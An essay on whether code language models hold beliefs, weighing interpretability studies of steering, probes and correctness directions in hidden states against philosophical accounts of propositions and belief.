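Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that this is a real problem for steering. They used a common type of steering vector to make a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The prompts contained scrambled examples, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for "cat", and the vector was meant to restore the correct task. They compared its effect with that of replacing the hidden states at the steered layer and every later layer with those from a run with correct examples. The vector achieved 54 per cent of this reference effect in Qwen and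 82 per cent in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference between runs with correct and scrambled examples. At natural size they achieved less than 2 per cent of the reference effect, and so did inserting the model's own state from a correct run at the steered layer alone.

The objection is weaker against the other experiments. Wu, Geiger and Millière inserted states from real runs, though combining them with the rest of a different run may still be unnatural. The vector Lucchetti and Guha describe is a plain average of natural differences, so it can't be larger than those differences are on average, but adding it at five layers could still have a cumulative effect that never occurs naturally.

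A fuller reply is to check whether the edited state affects later computation as a real one would. Shih and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that they had trained to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Each state consisted of a region, which depended only on which moves had occurred, and a phase, written as P or R, which also depended on their order. The researchers edited the hidden state for the latest phase letter so that it corresponded to the opposite phase, but left the letter in the text unchanged.

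The model predicted the next phase that followed from the edited phase in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules for the moves and 91 per cent under another. Random edits of the same kind produced such predictions in about 2 per cent of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction tended to change to match, so the edit was not simply forcing a particular answer. A state taken from a single real run worked as well as the constructed one. In these cases, the text gave the correct phase while the hidden state carried the wrong one. The model usually computed from the hidden state.

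This model was specially trained on an artificial task and taught to write down the phase at every step. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary code models store the value of `ys` in this way, but the same method can be applied to them.

### A false representation or none at all

Suppose a code model predicts that the three-line program prints 1. It may have a state that wrongly represents `ys` as a list. It may have no information about `ys` and write what people usually write after such lines. Or it may have the correct information and not use it.

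A probe for "list or None" can't settle this, because it must output one of the two even if the hidden state carries no information about either. Chen, Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their probe an eleventh option besides the ten digits. Even then, a wrong reading may come from the probe rather than the model. Gorgone and Carcassi, for example, found that their probes of SantaCoder misclassified whole numbers as decimals more often when variables had misleading names. The model may have misrepresented those numbers, or the names may only have made the type harder for the probes to detect.

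To show that the model misrepresents a variable, researchers would first have to identify a state that normally occurs when a variable is a list, and use swaps to confirm that the model relies on it. They would then look for that state at `ys` in the faulty program. If it was there, removing it should weaken the prediction that the program prints 1. If the model had no information about `ys`, the state would be absent, and the prediction would have to come from elsewhere.

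Like the change of move in the phase experiment, changing line 3 would help to show what the state stands for:

| Line 3 | If `ys` were the sorted list | With `ys` actually `None` |
|---|---|---|
| `print(ys[0])` | 1 | error |
| `print(len(ys))` | 3 | error |
| `print(ys is None)` | False | True |

A state that represents `ys` as a list should push the model towards the middle column in all three rows. If it affected only the first row, it would be better described as a tendency to output 1.

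The error also has to arise without an experimenter causing it. The closest natural cases are the 3.8 to 11.5 per cent of programs in which Chen, Guo and colleagues found that the later layers settled on a wrong digit. They counted a digit as settled if its probability averaged at least 50 per cent over the last quarter of the layers, and moving this threshold between 40 and 60 per cent shifted up to 6.9 per cent of the programs into or out of the group. They also asked only one question about each program, so a state that favours 7 might represent the variable as holding 7, or it might only make the model likely to write 7 next.

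## Whether the content of these states is propositional

The lines `if ys is None:` and `if ys is not None:` involve much the same concepts but test for opposite conditions. Evidence that a model's hidden states carry information about `ys` and about `None` therefore doesn't show which proposition the model represents, or whether it represents one at all. What it takes to represent a proposition depends on what propositions are, and philosophers disagree about that.

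### Sentences, possible worlds and maps

On one standard view, a proposition is a structure made of concepts, much as a sentence is made of words. Jerry Fodor similarly held that people think in an inner language, the language of thought, and that they believe something when they have a sentence of this language that plays the right role in their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer produces an internal sentence that gives A1 the value 4. If column B is set to double column A, the computer then produces another that gives B1 the value 8.

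Fodor's main evidence was that thought is productive and systematic. People can think indefinitely many new things, and anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. If thoughts were built from reusable parts, that would explain both facts. A mind could in principle lack such parts and have one state for "P" and another for "P and Q" with nothing in common, but then every new thought would need an entirely new state.

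Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The proposition that snow is white is the set of worlds in which snow is white. Such a set has no parts corresponding to "snow" and "white". To believe the proposition is, roughly, to take the actual world to be in the set.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson suggested that beliefs are like a map, as did Lewis in his later work. Maps also have reusable parts, since a map that can show the river north of the mountain can show the mountain north of the river. Maps have an advantage when beliefs change. Moving the mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to it, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to infer each change.

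The possible-worlds view is a theory of what someone believes, while the map and inner-sentence views are theories of how the brain or network stores it. The views can therefore be combined. For example, a map can be accurate in some possible worlds and inaccurate in others.

### Trying the accounts on program states

Suppose a program has two variables, x and y, and each can be −1, 0 or 1. The program then has nine possible states, written here as (x, y).

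| Proposition | Program states in which it is true |
|---|---|
| x is negative | (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) |
| x is negative and y is 0 | (−1, 0) |
| x is not negative | (0, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| x and y are equal | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) |

Computer scientists call "x is negative" an abstract state because it stands for a set of concrete ones:

⟦x < 0⟧ = {s ∈ S : s(x) < 0}

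Here S is the set of all nine program states, and s(x) is the value of x in state s. This works like a possible-worlds proposition, with program states in place of worlds. "And" gives the overlap of two sets, "not" gives everything outside a set, and one proposition entails another if its set lies inside the other's. This is also a practical way to reason about code. For example, running `y = x * x` from any of the three states in the first row leads to (−1, 1), so y ends up positive whatever it was before.

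This account can't distinguish two ways of picking out the same set. For example, `x < 0` and `x + 1 < 1` are true in exactly the same states, but a model might handle one correctly and not the other. The problem gets worse when the program and its input are fixed. In one of Chen, Bucur and colleagues' test cases, a running count reaches 63,250 at a certain point. Given the rules of Python, no run of that program on that input could produce a different count. "The count is 63,251" and "the count is 12" are therefore true in no possible run, so on this account they are the same proposition, the empty set. But they are different mistakes, and much of the research on code models is about mistakes of this kind.

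Stalnaker responded to such cases by saying that people can be ignorant of which proposition a piece of text expresses. This explanation works fairly well for sort(). Van Rossum could have designed it to return the list, so there are possible worlds in which `ys` is a list on line 3, and a model that treats `ys` as a list may represent Python as it is in those worlds. The explanation works less well for the count, because a model that answers 63,251 has more likely miscounted than misunderstood Python. The sentence-like account has no difficulty with the count, since the two wrong answers contain different numbers.

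Sentences can be too fine-grained to describe the content of a model's states. `x < 0` and `0 > x` are different sentences, but if a model uses the same hidden state for both, there may be no good reason to attribute one rather than the other. In that case, the set of program states in which `x` is negative is the better description.

A program state is rather like a map, with one place for each variable. If y is 5 and x changes from 3 to 7, x is no longer less than y, and nothing else has to be updated. Maps are worse at leaving details unspecified. A sentence can say that there are some lakes east of the mountain without saying how many or where, which is hard to draw. A map of a program could mark x as "negative", but marking each variable separately would lose the relations between them. Suppose x and y can each be −1, 0 or 1, and a model represents only that they are equal and aren't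 0. That leaves (−1, −1) and (1, 1), but a map that marks each variable as "−1 or 1" also allows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Course notes from the University of Hong Kong list conditional and disjunctive beliefs among the problems for the map theory. Such propositions are common in programming, for instance that a function returns `None` if the list is empty.

Inconsistency is also hard to explain with maps. If a model answers that `sort()` returns `None` but treats `ys` as a list, it would need at least two maps and some way of choosing between them. Something like this may happen in networks. Millière and Buckner report that the network trained on Othello games, which at first seemed to have a single model of the board, may instead use many local rules that sometimes conflict.

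### Whether binding variables to values is enough

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain why thought is systematic or explain it only by implementing the kind of symbol system Fodor had in mind. They meant both options as objections to neural networks as a theory of the mind. But the second option would support the claim that networks have beliefs, because a network that implements such a system has internal sentences.

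The transformer that followed chains of assignments has some of the structure that the sentence-like account requires. Wu, Geiger and Millière could change the value in a hidden state separately from the variable's name. Language models trained on ordinary text provide similar evidence. As Chalmers describes, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's hidden states, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could output whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. The third probe matters most because a text that mentions two people and two countries activates the same four concepts regardless of who lives in which country.

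These experiments involve very simple propositions, though. In the assignment programs, the only relation is that a variable has a value, and there is no "not", "or" or "every". A list of variables with their values can be described as a set of short sentences, but also as a table or a map. Some philosophers doubt that maps and sentences differ in an important way. There would be better evidence that the states are like sentences if researchers found a part of the hidden state that stands for "not" and could add it to a state for "`ys` is `None`" or to one for "x is negative", with the right effect each time.

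A language of thought would also have to allow new structures, and the evidence on this is mixed. Millière and Buckner report that transformers trained on artificial datasets recombine known words in familiar structures almost perfectly, but failed almost completely in a 2022 test with new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Later work attributed much of this failure to quirks in the test's answer format.

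### The argument that some networks can't have beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that neural networks of a certain kind contain nothing that could be a belief:

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be discrete, meaningful states that separately cause behaviour and other beliefs.
2. A network that spreads its information over all its weights has no such states.
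3. So if networks of this kind are the right model of the human mind, there are no beliefs.

They defended only this conditional and thought it was too early to say whether human minds work like that. This uncertainty doesn't matter for a code model, which is a neural network. The remaining question is whether the second step is true of it.

Beliefs are discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues use the example of Inspector Clouseau to show that beliefs are separate causes. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes there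 is a fact about which one he used. We assume the same about a programmer who replaces `xs.sort()` with `sorted(xs)`. She may have done it because `sort()` returns `None`, or because she needs the original order of `xs` later.

To illustrate the second step, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to output a value above 0.9 for ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training data. They trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's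 representation of one proposition played a causal role in a given answer.

The widespread differences in this comparison don't show that the new proposition had widespread effects, because even two networks trained on identical data usually end up with different weights unless they start from the same ones.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts something like the first step, but argues that a belief can be a discrete cause even if no discrete part of the network corresponds to it. Her analogy is the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, although the gene's complicated chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also mentions a simple network by Forster and Saidel that stores representations in a distributed way but can still gain or lose a single one. Ramsey and colleagues would need a separate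 argument that distributed representations have no effects, and Egan points out that they don't give one.

This still leaves the question of how anyone could tell which belief was the cause. Andy Clark proposed that a belief causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that this test can rule out the real cause. Suppose Clouseau inferred from his belief about the train that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Removing a state from a network has the same problem if the model has a backup. But researchers can also trace which states carried the information in the original run, as Wu, Geiger and Millière did for shorter chains.

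Other critics suggested that the first network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in its four hidden units when it receives that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues object that these patterns are too brief, since a standing belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, lasts for years. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they see no way to distinguish the causal role of one such disposition from that of another.

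This objection is reasonable for standing beliefs, such as that `sort()` returns `None`. It is much weaker for a judgement about a program's state, which has to last only while the model is working on that program. Ramsey and colleagues also assumed that a network has at most one pattern of activity at a time. A transformer has a separate hidden state for each token, so it can hold information about many variables at once.

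### Separable features and edited facts

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their networks might contain a discrete encoding that nobody had noticed, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that such an encoding was likely. Researchers now have much better tools for looking for one.

The features that sparse autoencoders find, such as the "code error" feature, are one candidate for discrete beliefs. A feature is usually spread over many units, so it can have a fairly clear meaning even if single units are as hard to interpret as Ramsey and colleagues supposed. But Chalmers rules out a separate feature for every proposition, and expects that models would have to represent most propositions by combining features that stand for concepts. Features are therefore better evidence for discrete parts of propositions than for discrete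 beliefs.

Experiments that edit a single fact are closer to what the argument requires. Chalmers describes one by Meng and colleagues (2022) on the language model GPT-J. They gave it the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted its activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time and found that certain activations in a middle layer were especially important for recovering the answer. When researchers changed the weights of that layer to make the model answer "Rome", it also began to advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. We would expect this if the edit had replaced one belief with another.

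But other results don't fit this description. The edited model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edits also seemed to depend on particular words, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. This suggests the edit changed a link from certain words to a city more than it changed a proposition the model could use in either direction.

A similar experiment with code would edit a model so that it treats sort() as returning the sorted list. If this changed a single belief about sort(), the model should predict that `ys is None` is False on line 3 of the three-line program. It should still treat reverse(), another list method, as returning `None`. But other changes can be acceptable. Egan notes that if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that nobody can currently reach him by phone.

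The second step of the argument therefore looks doubtful for judgements about a program's state, because researchers have changed a value and a variable's name separately, though only in a small model trained for the purpose. The editing results for standing beliefs about the language are too uneven to refute that step.

### Generalised propositional attitudes

Chalmers proposes loosening the notion of a propositional attitude. His generalised propositional attitudes can have contents that aren't structured like sentences, as when a mouse has a map-like representation of places. They still have to represent the world as being some way, so they can be true or false. Researchers can describe their contents as sets of possible worlds or as spatial structures. The attitudes can also differ from ordinary belief and desire. They don't require consciousness or a mind, and even a thermostat can represent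 that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70.

The advantage for code models is that researchers can say what a model's state gets wrong without first deciding whether it is structured like a sentence or a map. In the example with nine program states, a model's state that represents x as negative is wrong in six of them, whatever its structure.

An obvious objection is that this changes the subject. Ramsey and colleagues made a similar complaint about William Lycan, who was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense view of belief and still say he was talking about belief. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. Ramsey and colleagues argued that, on a view as tolerant as Lycan's, one might as well say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and that earlier chemists were very wrong about it.

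Stich later decided that this reply was a mistake. He came to think that when a theory turns out to be badly wrong about the things it describes, there is usually no correct theory of reference to settle whether its terms still refer to anything. If so, the claim that there are no beliefs may be neither true nor false. Chalmers takes the related view that there are several notions close to belief, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly about words.

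The objection is right that a generalised attitude isn't automatically a belief, but Chalmers doesn't claim that it is, and he treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs as a separate question. His notion can support the explanation that a model predicted 1 because it represented `ys` as a list, but it doesn't show that the model believed this in the sense that a programmer might, since a thermostat has generalised attitudes too. Still, a simple thermostat can represent little besides the temperature, while a model that binds variables to values can represent any of its variables as having any of many values, including combinations that weren't in its training data.

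## Belief as an internal state with a role

For representationalists, a hidden state that represents `ys` as a list might be a belief or only a supposition, depending on what it affects. A supposition should affect only the exercise it belongs to, whereas a belief should affect everything it is relevant to, including what output the model predicts, whether the model repairs line 2 and how it answers a question about `ys`.

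*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) suggests looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and then uses that mark, along with other information, to produce its output.

They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on it. Suppose someone asks a programmer how confident she is that her program will pass its tests. He promises her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it passes and 1 − x² dollars if it fails, where x is the credence she states. If her real credence is p, she can expect to receive

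p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

dollars, which is highest when x = p. With a credence of 0.7, she can expect 79 cents if she is honest and only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. But researchers can read and change a model's hidden states far more precisely than anyone can read or change a programmer's brain.

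Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for calling a representation belief-like:

- accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should know the truth;
- coherence: it is logically consistent, doesn't depend on wording, and extends to combinations with "not" and "and";
- uniformity: researchers can decode it in the same way across different subjects;
- use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

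A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be useful to researchers, so they exclude any that nobody could measure or interpret. This requirement makes sense as a standard of evidence but would be odd as part of a definition of belief, since a model could have a belief that researchers lacked the tools to find.

### A direction for correct code

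The best-studied candidate in code models is a state that represents a program as correct, meaning that the program passes its tests. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, introduce this state with the task of summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B gives a higher probability to a program that wrongly goes through the odd positions than to a correct one, and its stated confidence doesn't favour the correct program either.

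To find out whether the hidden states do better, the researchers gave a model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. They recorded the hidden state at the last token and found the direction v along which the differences within pairs varied most. They then scored each new program x by how far its hidden state h(x) lay along that direction:

score(x) = h(x) · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

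If each hidden state had only two numbers, and correct programs differed from incorrect ones only in h₁, v would be (1, 0) and the score would be h₁.

The main test measured how often each method gave its highest score to the one correct program among four. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the others were failed attempts by other models, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The researchers compared the direction with the average log-probability of each program's tokens and with the model's stated confidence, which they obtained both on a seven-step scale and as a choice between True and False. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, using whichever form of stated confidence did better. BigCodeBench's tasks are longer than HumanEval's and use real software libraries.

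| Model | BigCodeBench: probability | BigCodeBench: stated confidence | BigCodeBench: hidden state | HumanEval: probability | HumanEval: stated confidence | HumanEval: hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

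The hidden states did best in every case. A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested 576 combinations of method, prompt, data and model. Subtracting the average hidden state for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones worked better than using the direction of greatest variation, probably because that direction can reflect length or formatting rather than correctness. With the best settings for BigCodeBench, choices based on this difference were correct 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

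### Accuracy

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, not just reasonable errors, because they want a model's true beliefs to help explain its success. Researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the right answer, which is easy to find for programs with good tests. The correctness directions are fairly accurate.

However, other properties can coincide with correctness in the test data. Every correct program was a reference solution and every incorrect one was a model's attempt, so a direction that detected only the style of reference solutions could score 100 per cent. The output probabilities suggest that the models do distinguish the two groups. On BigCodeBench, the models gave the reference solution the highest probability only about 5 per cent of the time, which is far below chance.

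Ribeiro and Devanbu also ran a test without this difference. Each model wrote ten programs for each task, and they used the direction to pick the best one. On BigCodeBench, the top choice worked for 1.4 per cent of tasks with Mistral, 4.9 with Qwen, 0.8 with CodeLlama and 6.8 with OpenCoder. A random choice did slightly better for all four (3.5, 5.7, 1.6 and 7.6 per cent). Few of the programs worked, so no method could have scored highly, but these results show no sign of the signal that had picked out the reference solution more than half the time. The HumanEval results were mixed. With Qwen, the top choice worked for 85.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 64.5 for a random choice, but with OpenCoder it worked for only 63.6 per cent, compared with 76.9.

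*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one feature in Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model, reliably predicts errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.821. However, the model solved only 29.9 per cent of the problems. Anyone who predicted failure every time would catch all the errors, be right in 70.1 per cent of cases and get an F1 score of

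2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) ≈ 0.824

So the score doesn't show that the feature predicts anything. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that the feature has a higher value for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and this feature gave about 0.6, so it carries a little information. The researchers also read the feature at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. At that point it can represent at most that the model will probably get the problem wrong, not that a particular program is faulty.

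Much larger models show a stronger signal when they work as agents. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts by two models to repair or extend real software. They trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether the code at that moment passed its tests. The AUC reached 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.5.

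The shuffled labels show that the probes found something real in the hidden states, but not that they found a judgement about the code. The code fails its tests at the start of every attempt, so a probe that detected only whether the agent had already made its changes would score above chance. Agents also run tests as they work, so the hidden states could contain test results that the model has just read.

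The same problem affects the most surprising result, that probes can predict whether the code will pass its tests many steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUCs on the two benchmarks were 0.77 and 0.82 for the current code, and about 0.55 and 0.65 for the code 25 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues conclude that agents anticipate programs they haven't yet written, but agents typically made only two edits in about 52 steps, so the code was often the same 25 steps later. The hidden states may also reflect the difficulty of the task, which doesn't change.

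### Coherence

A model with coherent credences about two programs, A and B, would satisfy

c(A is correct) + c(A is not correct) = 1

c(A and B are both correct) ≤ c(A is correct)

and would have the same credence however someone worded the question. Researchers can check this without knowing whether either program works.

Researchers can't yet test the correctness direction for coherence. As Ribeiro and Devanbu explain, its score can rank programs for the same task, but it doesn't by itself classify any of them as correct. A score of 3.1 is not a credence, so scores need not add up to 1 as credences in a claim and its negation should. The studies also don't test how the score changes when a prompt states that a program is *not* correct or that two programs are both correct. This is a serious gap, because similar probes for the truth of ordinary sentences have failed on sentences containing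 "not".

Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a direction on prompts that asked the model to consider how correct the code was, and read it at the last token. On BigCodeBench, choosing with this direction was correct 63 to 69 per cent of the time when the test prompts asked the same thing, but only 37 to 55 per cent when they contained just the task and the code. The programs were the same, so a stable belief about them should not have depended so much on the prompt. A representationalist could reply that the model, as people often do, forms a belief about correctness only when something raises the question, but this would not explain why the prompts without the question generally worked better on HumanEval.

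Rewriting the code made much less difference. Ribeiro and colleagues damaged reference solutions with a single edit, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`. They then had a language model rewrite the damaged programs without changing what they did, for instance by renaming variables, and kept the rewrites that still failed in the same way. A direction fitted to pairs of correct and damaged programs from BigCodeBench separated new pairs with 83.3 per cent accuracy. With the rewrites included, accuracy was 81.7 per cent. This is some evidence for coherence, although only the damaged programs were reworded.

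### Uniformity

If a direction represents correctness, it should work on programs from sources other than the one researchers used to find it. The table shows how often selecting among four programs with directions from different sources gave a correct choice, averaged over the four models and several kinds of prompt. MBPP+ is a set of beginners' problems, and a language model generated the artificial tasks.

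| Source of the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs from the same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+ | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Artificial tasks | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Single-edit pairs from the same benchmark | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Single-edit pairs from the other benchmark | 22.2 | 29.8 |

The direction derived from the single-edit pairs did worse than guessing on BigCodeBench, although these pairs should give the purest signal because the two programs in each differ only in the fault. This was partly because the direction worked best in a different layer there, and choosing the layer with BigCodeBench's own data raised the score to 32.9 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is different from judging independent attempts.

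Another possible explanation is that the direction detects unnatural code. A randomly edited program usually reads less naturally than the original. On BigCodeBench, however, the models assigned higher probabilities to the failed attempts than to the reference solution, so a direction that favoured natural code would usually select a failed attempt. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it fits the results less well on HumanEval, where the single-edit direction was right 47.6 per cent of the time although the models' probabilities favoured the reference solution only about as often as chance.

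Silva and colleagues' probes transferred better. When they trained a probe on one benchmark and applied it to the other, the AUC for passing the tests, or for failing fewer than before, fell by only 0.04 to 0.09. But both benchmarks involve the same kind of work with the same agent software, and a probe that detected progress through the task would transfer too.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than this, because they want the same decoding to work for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and anything else the model has beliefs about. A direction that tracks whether code is correct might not work for those other subjects. It could represent the concept of correctness, which is part of the content of many thoughts, rather than indicate what the model takes to be true. A programmer uses that concept even when she only supposes, without believing, that her program is correct. Researchers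 could test which of the two the direction represents by checking whether it also separates true from false statements about Python, such as "sort() returns `None`" and "sort() returns a list".

### Use

Ribeiro and Devanbu present the correctness direction as a way to choose among programs without running them. In that application, the researchers rather than the model use the direction. It is useful to them because it does better than the model's own probabilities and stated confidence, which suggests that the model makes little use of it in producing either. Silva and colleagues did not change any hidden states, and they acknowledge that their probes can't show whether agents use the information the probes detect.

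The sparse-autoencoder study did intervene. Raising one feature fixed a few wrong programs but broke a larger share of the correct ones. In one successful case, the task was to write a program that counts how often each character occurs in a string. The model's original program returned zero for every character, but with the feature raised, the model wrote a loop that counted them correctly.

The researchers also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write to this feature's direction. This broke 83.6 per cent of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0 per cent when they removed an unrelated feature. They conclude that the feature is necessary for generating correct code. But the broken outputs were comments or empty strings rather than plausible programs with bugs, and the tokens that the feature makes more likely are mostly spaces, tabs and comment signs. The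 model may therefore need this direction to write any code, correct or not.

Another problem is that the features that best predicted success or failure were not the ones the researchers raised or removed to steer the model, so the study doesn't identify any single state that both tracks correctness and affects what the model writes. A direct test would take a direction that predicts correctness well and change it while the model reads a working program. If the model then called the program faulty or tried to repair it, that would be evidence that the model uses that direction.

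### States cut off from other reasoning

Even a state that met all four conditions fairly well might not be a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich pointed out that people have many information-carrying states that help produce their beliefs but aren't beliefs. The visual system, for example, estimates distance partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Some state must register these differences, and it affects what a person sees and does, but she can't report the differences or reason about them.

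Stich identified two features that mark the distinction. People can normally become aware of their beliefs, and their beliefs can combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones. States in early vision have neither feature. Stich's best example of the second feature comes from language. Suppose a woman's language system relies on a certain rule of grammar, and she believes that if this rule is correct, Chomsky is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the state that stores the rule is available for understanding sentences and little else. If she had *believed* the rule was correct, she could have drawn the conclusion immediately.

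Researchers can test whether a language model can report the information in its internal states, though whether it is aware of anything is a separate question. Ribeiro and Devanbu found that, on BigCodeBench, using Mistral's hidden states to choose a program gave the correct one 51.1 per cent of the time, while using its stated confidence did so only 28.9 per cent of the time. If the hidden states represented correctness, this would mean that the model could report little of what it represented, just as people can report little of what their early visual processing represents.

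That conclusion would be premature. If the direction detects the style of reference solutions, the model has made no judgement about correctness to report. The measure of stated confidence is also questionable. Qwen's stated confidence was right only 7.0 per cent of the time on HumanEval, which is worse than chance, so something about the prompts or the scoring must have favoured the wrong programs.

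Stich's point about inference suggests a better experiment. Researchers could show a model a program and add an arbitrary rule, such as that the meeting is on Tuesday if the program fails its tests and on Thursday if it passes. They could then change the hidden state that seems to represent correctness and ask which day the meeting is. If the answer changed, the model would be combining the state with new information on an unrelated subject, as a person does with a belief. If the change affected only the next few tokens of code, the state would be more like the stored rule of grammar.

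The correctness studies include no such experiment, so we can't yet tell which side their directions fall on. The evidence for integration is slightly better for states that represent particular values. In the model that Shih and colleagues trained, an edited phase combined with whatever move came next. But the model was trained on that narrow task, and the visual system also combines its states according to fixed rules.

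A model can overcome this kind of isolation by writing things down. Once it has written "`ys` is `None`, so line 3 will fail", it can use that sentence when generating any later token, whatever the subject. A state that is isolated at first can therefore lead to a judgement that the model can use more widely, much as early vision leads a person to believe that a cup is within reach.

### Whether beliefs need desires

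The role of a belief traditionally includes its connection to action. A programmer's belief that `ys` is `None` leads her to change line 2 only if she wants the program to run. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) therefore divides the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts, one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act.

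They argue that language models have representations because they meet the requirements of each theory considered. These theories require a representation to carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. In response to the objection that models merely memorise, they cite a network that learned addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. It later developed a general method, and the memorised answers disappeared.

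They leave open whether models have dispositions to act, which they think depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Because they hold that belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations, they do not conclude that models have beliefs.

Some philosophers define belief and desire in terms of each other. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. On this account, it makes little sense to ask what a system without desires believes, because either every action counts as satisfying its desires,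 and it believes everything, or none does, and it believes nothing.

The pairing also means that a single action is compatible with many beliefs. A model that answers "1" for the three-line program may believe that `ys` is a list and aim to answer correctly, or it may know that `ys` is `None` and aim to supply a typical wrong answer for a quiz.

Representationalists rely less on desires, since they can explain a state's content by what it carries information about or what it has the function of indicating. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that true beliefs help ordinary agents get what they want, but argue that a language model's true beliefs could explain its skilled performance even if it wants nothing. This is plausible for a simple prediction. If a state that represents `ys` as `None` causes the model to predict an error, the explanation seems complete without mentioning what the model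 wants.

But a state that could only trigger that one prediction would be hard to distinguish from a reflex. A belief, by contrast, leads to different actions depending on the goal. The same belief about `ys` should lead to a repair if the task is to make the program run, to a warning if the task is to review it, and to no change if the user wants an example of a common mistake. In a code model, the prompt can supply the goal. Researchers could keep the program fixed, vary the task, and intervene on the model's hidden states to check whether the same state contributes to the appropriate action each time. If it did, the state would have much of the role of a belief, whether or not the model has desires of its own.

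## Belief, imitation, and who the believer would be

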